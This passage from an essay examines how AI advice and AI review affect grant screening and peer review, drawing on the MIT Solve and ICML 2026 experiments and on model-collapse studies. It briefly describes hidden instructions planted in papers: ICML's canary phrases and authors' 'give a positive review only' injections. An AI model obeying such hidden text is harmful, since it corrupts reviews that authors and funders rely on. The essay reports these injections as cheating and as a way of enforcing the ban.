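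Given examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each application. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI advice, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's estimates.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
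| Screeners' decisions that matched the AI's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Applications passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Passed although the AI would fail them on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Passed although the AI would fail them on a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Written reasons made little difference on factual criteria but had a clear effect on matters of opinion, where unaided screeners also disagreed most with the AI. Experts were swayed about as much as the students overall. If one model advised many funders, its influence might therefore be greatest where funders have the best reasons to differ.

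Still, the screeners were far from obedient. Their agreement with the AI rose from 54 to 75 per cent, as it would if they had adopted its verdict about 46 per cent of the time and otherwise judged as before. In the ten-funder example, following the shared verdict half the time left the tenants with a 72 per cent chance. The comparison is rough because an institution could require more obedience than the experiment did, or give reviewers more than two and a half minutes.

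The AI also passed only 42 per cent of the applications, because the researchers had set its threshold to reject more than half. The extra rejections show that people follow strict AI advice, not that language models are strict by default. The criteria came from MIT Solve, so the experiment doesn't test models' default criteria either.

Write-ups of this experiment differ on whether the advice improved decisions. The first reported that screeners given recommendations without reasons picked better applications, as rated by outside judges, than screeners in either of the other conditions. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found that both kinds of advice beat unaided screening, but that including reasons made screeners follow the advice more often without improving their decisions.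 They also found signs that reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the newest version again found an improvement only from bare recommendations. Screeners who saw written reasons rejected more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In all versions, bare recommendations helped and adding reasons brought no further gain.

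*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the cleanest design is to withhold the model's reasons during screening. But applicants who receive only a "fail" have no reasons to respond to. Some of MIT Solve's screeners suggested recording their own opinion before they saw the AI's. A funder could have screeners do this and still provide the model's reasons, although each application would take longer.

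### A randomised ban on AI

Kim and colleagues ran a large randomised trial at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 papers. They compared two policies for reviewers and found almost no difference in decisions. One policy banned language models completely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, draft a review or suggest questions.

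ICML let authors ban reviewers from using AI on their papers. From the 16,877 papers whose authors didn't, the researchers chose a tenth at random and applied the ban anyway. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 per cent of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7 per cent longer when the policy allowed AI, and the people overseeing the reviews rated these slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer.

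The researchers also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random and compared reviews of the same paper. Across 940 papers, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.002 points. The permissive policy again led to slightly longer reviews, but this time not to better ratings.

These results differ from those of the earlier *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), which compared reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024. When the scores differed, the AI-assisted review had the higher one in 53.4 per cent of pairs. The paper also linked AI-assisted reviews to higher acceptance rates. But those reviewers had chosen whether to use AI, and the models and the conference were different. At *Organization Science*, editors' rejection rates barely varied with the amount of AI writing in reviews.

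The ICML trial tested a policy rather than the effect of AI use, and many reviewers broke the rules. A detector classed only 48 per cent of sampled reviews as human-written when reviewers had been randomly banned from using AI, compared with 35 per cent when they were allowed to use it. The policy therefore changed about one review in eight. If it could affect scores only through those reviews, AI use could still raise or lower a review's score by about half a point within the trial's margin of error.

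ICML tried to enforce the ban by hiding instructions in the papers. These told any model reading them to include two randomly chosen phrases in its reply. About 1.5 per cent of reviews under the ban contained both phrases, and the conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule. The detector and survey results suggest that many more violations went unnoticed, so an institution that bans AI to preserve independent judgement may get less independence than it expects.

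Average scores also can't show whether reviewers raised a narrower range of points, so Gusev's finding that ICLR reviews increasingly overlap is compatible with the trial's finding that decisions stayed the same. The permissive policy also left judgement to human reviewers, at least officially, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if a funder asked a model to judge its applications.

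### Writing for the expected reader

Applicants could also narrow an institution's judgement before anyone reviews their plans. If a tenants' group expects a model to read its application, it might first ask a chatbot how to improve it, then add a budget, some indicators and the secretary's name as project owner. A panel that values open meetings could then read 50 applications without learning that any of the applicants had planned one.

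Michael Power described something similar in organisations that reshape themselves so that auditors can inspect them. AI reviewers would add their own incentives, such as the preference for confident writing that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured. A cruder way to write for an AI reviewer is to hide instructions inside a paper. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites research on such instructions, one of which reads "give a positive review only". Hiding an instruction is cheating and leaves the paper's argument unchanged, whereas the worry about plans is about honest applicants who change what they propose.

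This route depends on two things nobody seems to have measured: how many grant applicants expect an AI reader, and whether those who do change their projects or only the wording. The tenants might name the secretary on the form but keep making decisions at the meeting, which would make their plan slightly dishonest but leave the kitchen the same. The harm would be greater if the funder later held the secretary responsible, because the secretary would then have a reason to overrule the meeting.

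The ICML trial can't settle this, because authors had already written their papers when the researchers assigned the policies. A funder could run a better test by telling a random half of applicants, before they write, that a model will comment on every application. Researchers would compare the two groups' plans and visit the projects a year later. If the informed group's plans named more owners, but as many of its projects made decisions at open meetings as in the other group, then expecting a model's comments would have changed what applicants wrote more than how they ran their projects.

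### Copying other institutions

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Organisations give in to those they depend on, such as funders and governments. When they are unsure what works, they copy others that seem successful or legitimate. Their staff also bring similar ideas from the same training and professional networks. These pressures can spread a practice even if it works no better than the alternatives.

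All three could spread AI review. A government department might require its grantees to use a particular reviewing tool, a small foundation might adopt one because a larger one has, and programme officers might learn the same prompts on the same course. Grant Guardian shows some signs of the second and third. A manager at a United Way branch found it through a LinkedIn post, and the president of the foundation that built it expected a "massive surge in adoption" as grant makers told their peers about it. But the manager also estimates that a report that used to take analysts hours now takes two or three minutes. That saving is reason enough to adopt the tool, even for a grant maker that doesn't care about looking legitimate.

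Institutions that adopt the same AI reviewer won't necessarily judge documents the same way. Foundations could use it differently, just as Bay Area nonprofits produced remarkably different strategic plans, even though they often wrote them because a funder required it. Conferences have also taken different approaches to AI review so far. Their trials differ in what the AI does and who sees the result, and their rules range from a complete ban to a disclosure requirement.

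Evidence is missing on whether funders that adopt the same AI reviewer start to choose more similar projects. Private foundations in the United States list their grants in public tax returns, so researchers could compare the lists before and after each foundation adopted a tool. Foundations that adopted the tool later could serve as a comparison group for those that adopted it early. If grants became more similar only among adopters, that would suggest that the tool was the cause, although a foundation might change its priorities at the same time as it adopts a tool.

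### AI reviewers that learn from AI reviews

The three routes could reinforce themselves if AI reviews become training data for later models. Ho, Liu and colleagues simulated this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026). They trained it on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained several successors on reviews of 2024 papers. One was trained only on official reviews, and the others had a third, two-thirds or all of those reviews replaced with the first model's.

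Each successor then reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of which had appeared in training. The table shows results for three of them. The effective number of ratings measures how widely a model uses the rating scale, and is calculated here from the study's entropy figures. The last column gives the average difference between three reviews of the same paper, measured with embeddings.

| AI-written share of training reviews | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 6 | Effective number of ratings | Difference between reviews |
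|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 33.4% | 5.0 | 0.159 |
| A third | 8.9% | 43.3% | 4.4 | 0.153 |
| All | 11.2% | 40.0% | 4.5 | 0.142 |

Training on AI reviews moved ratings towards the middle, and most of that change had occurred by the time AI reviews made up a third of the training data. Ratings rose most for weak papers. When an official reviewer had given a 3, the model trained entirely on AI reviews gave a 5 or 6 in 68.5 per cent of cases, compared with 54.7 per cent for the model trained on official reviews. Reviews of the same paper also became steadily more alike. In the researchers' example, the model trained on official reviews identified several separate weaknesses in a paper about generating videos, while the model trained on AI reviews mostly repeated that the results were unconvincing.

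A second round of training showed that the loss of variety can build up. When this round used only AI reviews, successors of a model already trained on AI reviews wrote reviews of the same paper that differed 7.9 per cent less than those of models without the earlier exposure. This gap almost disappeared when the second round used only official reviews, so fresh human judgement seems to undo much of the effect.

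Ho and colleagues also tried to restore variety without retraining the model. They calculated the average difference between its internal activity on official reviews and on its own reviews, then added part of that difference to its activity while it wrote. Reviews of different papers became slightly more varied, but repeated reviews of the same paper became even more alike.

The choice of model may matter more than a round of training on AI reviews. Reviews from Llama without any training on reviews differed by only 0.075, about half as much as those from the most affected successor. Qwen3.6, a larger general-purpose model, scored 0.048. These results conflict with *ScholarPeer*, where models fine-tuned on past reviews had the lowest diversity scores, so the ranking probably depends on how researchers train the models and sample their text.

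The experiments used one small model family, and embeddings can't show whether the lost variety included useful criticisms. Nobody outside the companies that train commercial models knows how many AI reviews enter the training data. The loop also seems more likely for scientific papers than for plans, because ICLR publishes its reviews and most funders keep theirs private. A funder could still create its own loop by training a model on its past decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* notes that such a model inherits the biases of the panels that made those decisions. It recommends training on later results where possible, but a funder has no results for projects that it rejected and nobody built.

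### The case for common criteria

Variety in judgement isn't always worth protecting. The Swedish fellowship applications that Sandström and Thelwall gave to language models became famous in 1997, when Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores from the human panels. A reviewer who applies one published standard and never sees the applicant's name has fewer chances to favour a friend or penalise a woman. The tenants, who know nobody at the foundation, might prefer such a reviewer to a panel that knows and trusts somebody else.

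Human judgement of grants is also erratic. Sandström and Thelwall report that the correlation between two reviewers' scores is often between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.3, two reviewers would agree on which of two proposals is better only about 60 per cent of the time. In *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna of MIT Solve write that AI support made less experienced reviewers' decisions more consistent, but didn't make the reviewers much faster. They propose that a model first check factual requirements, and people then judge impact, innovation and the organisation's capacity.

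Common criteria could also help applicants who can't pay a consultant. Consultants sell knowledge of what funders expect, and a model can provide much of it for free, though richer applicants can use the same models and still hire a consultant. If the funder publishes its criteria, the tenants can check their page against them before they apply. The United Way manager liked Grant Guardian partly because every applicant faces the same financial criteria and nobody has to guess what they are. That is a funder's view, and no study here measures whether applicants without consultants do better when a funder uses AI.

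AI reviewers can also add points that a human panel misses, as they did in the comparison of *Nature* reviews. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, which Kim and colleagues describe, 27 per cent of reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which reviews had been revised found them more informative. In an earlier experiment, only one of 79 human reviews identified an error that researchers had inserted into a paper. A reader that checks everything might catch a dangerous gas supply in a kitchen plan.

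### Disagreement about values, and noise

Common criteria can help or harm, depending on why reviewers disagreed before adopting them. Reviewers may differ because they value different things, or because one was tired and another skipped a page. The ten-funder example can represent either kind of disagreement. In both cases below, the funders' average probability of accepting the kitchen is 0.2.

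| Why the funders differ | Separate funders | One shared standard |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: each funder would accept the plan one time in five | 89% | 20% |
| Values: two funders always support projects run by open meetings, and eight never do | 100% | 100% if they adopt the two funders' standard, 0% if they adopt the eight's |

If the funders disagree because of noise, the tenants need to apply to all ten to get their 89 per cent chance, and so does everyone else, including people with bad plans. Everyone then puts a lot of work into applications whose results depend largely on chance. If the funders disagree because they have different values, the tenants could apply only to the two that support their kind of project. But if those two then adopted the majority's AI reviewer, the tenants would lose both as possible funders, even though no funder had become less careful.

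A funder can distinguish noise from lasting differences between reviewers by asking them to score the same plan again after a few weeks. If one reviewer gives the kitchen 8 and then 4, the difference is noise. If a reviewer who cares about shared decisions gives it 8 both times and a programme officer gives it 4 both times, they probably differ in their standards or in what they know. Sandström and Thelwall's summary of the research suggests that such differences are common, since reviewers often put different weight on originality, feasibility and an applicant's record.

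However, a difference can be consistent over time and still not be worth keeping, as with the Swedish panels' systematic preference for men. Boltanski and Thévenot's theory offers a partial test, which is whether people can defend a judgement in public by appealing to some common good. A funder can openly defend supporting projects in which everyone affected has a vote, but not marking women down.

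Funders can reduce noise without agreeing on one standard. Each could publish its own criteria and either have two people apply them or have a model check the funder's decisions against them. The civic funder and the funder that wants a budget would then each treat similar tenants alike, but they would still choose different projects.

AI could also help a panel consider a plan it would otherwise dismiss. *Innovating with Generative AI* suggests having a model write the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. For the kitchen, that case might be that a weekly meeting spreads responsibility better than a named owner who could move away. The MIT Solve experiment is a reason for caution, since people may follow well-written reasons whether or not they are right. A funder that tried this would need to check whether the plans it funded because of these arguments went on to do well.
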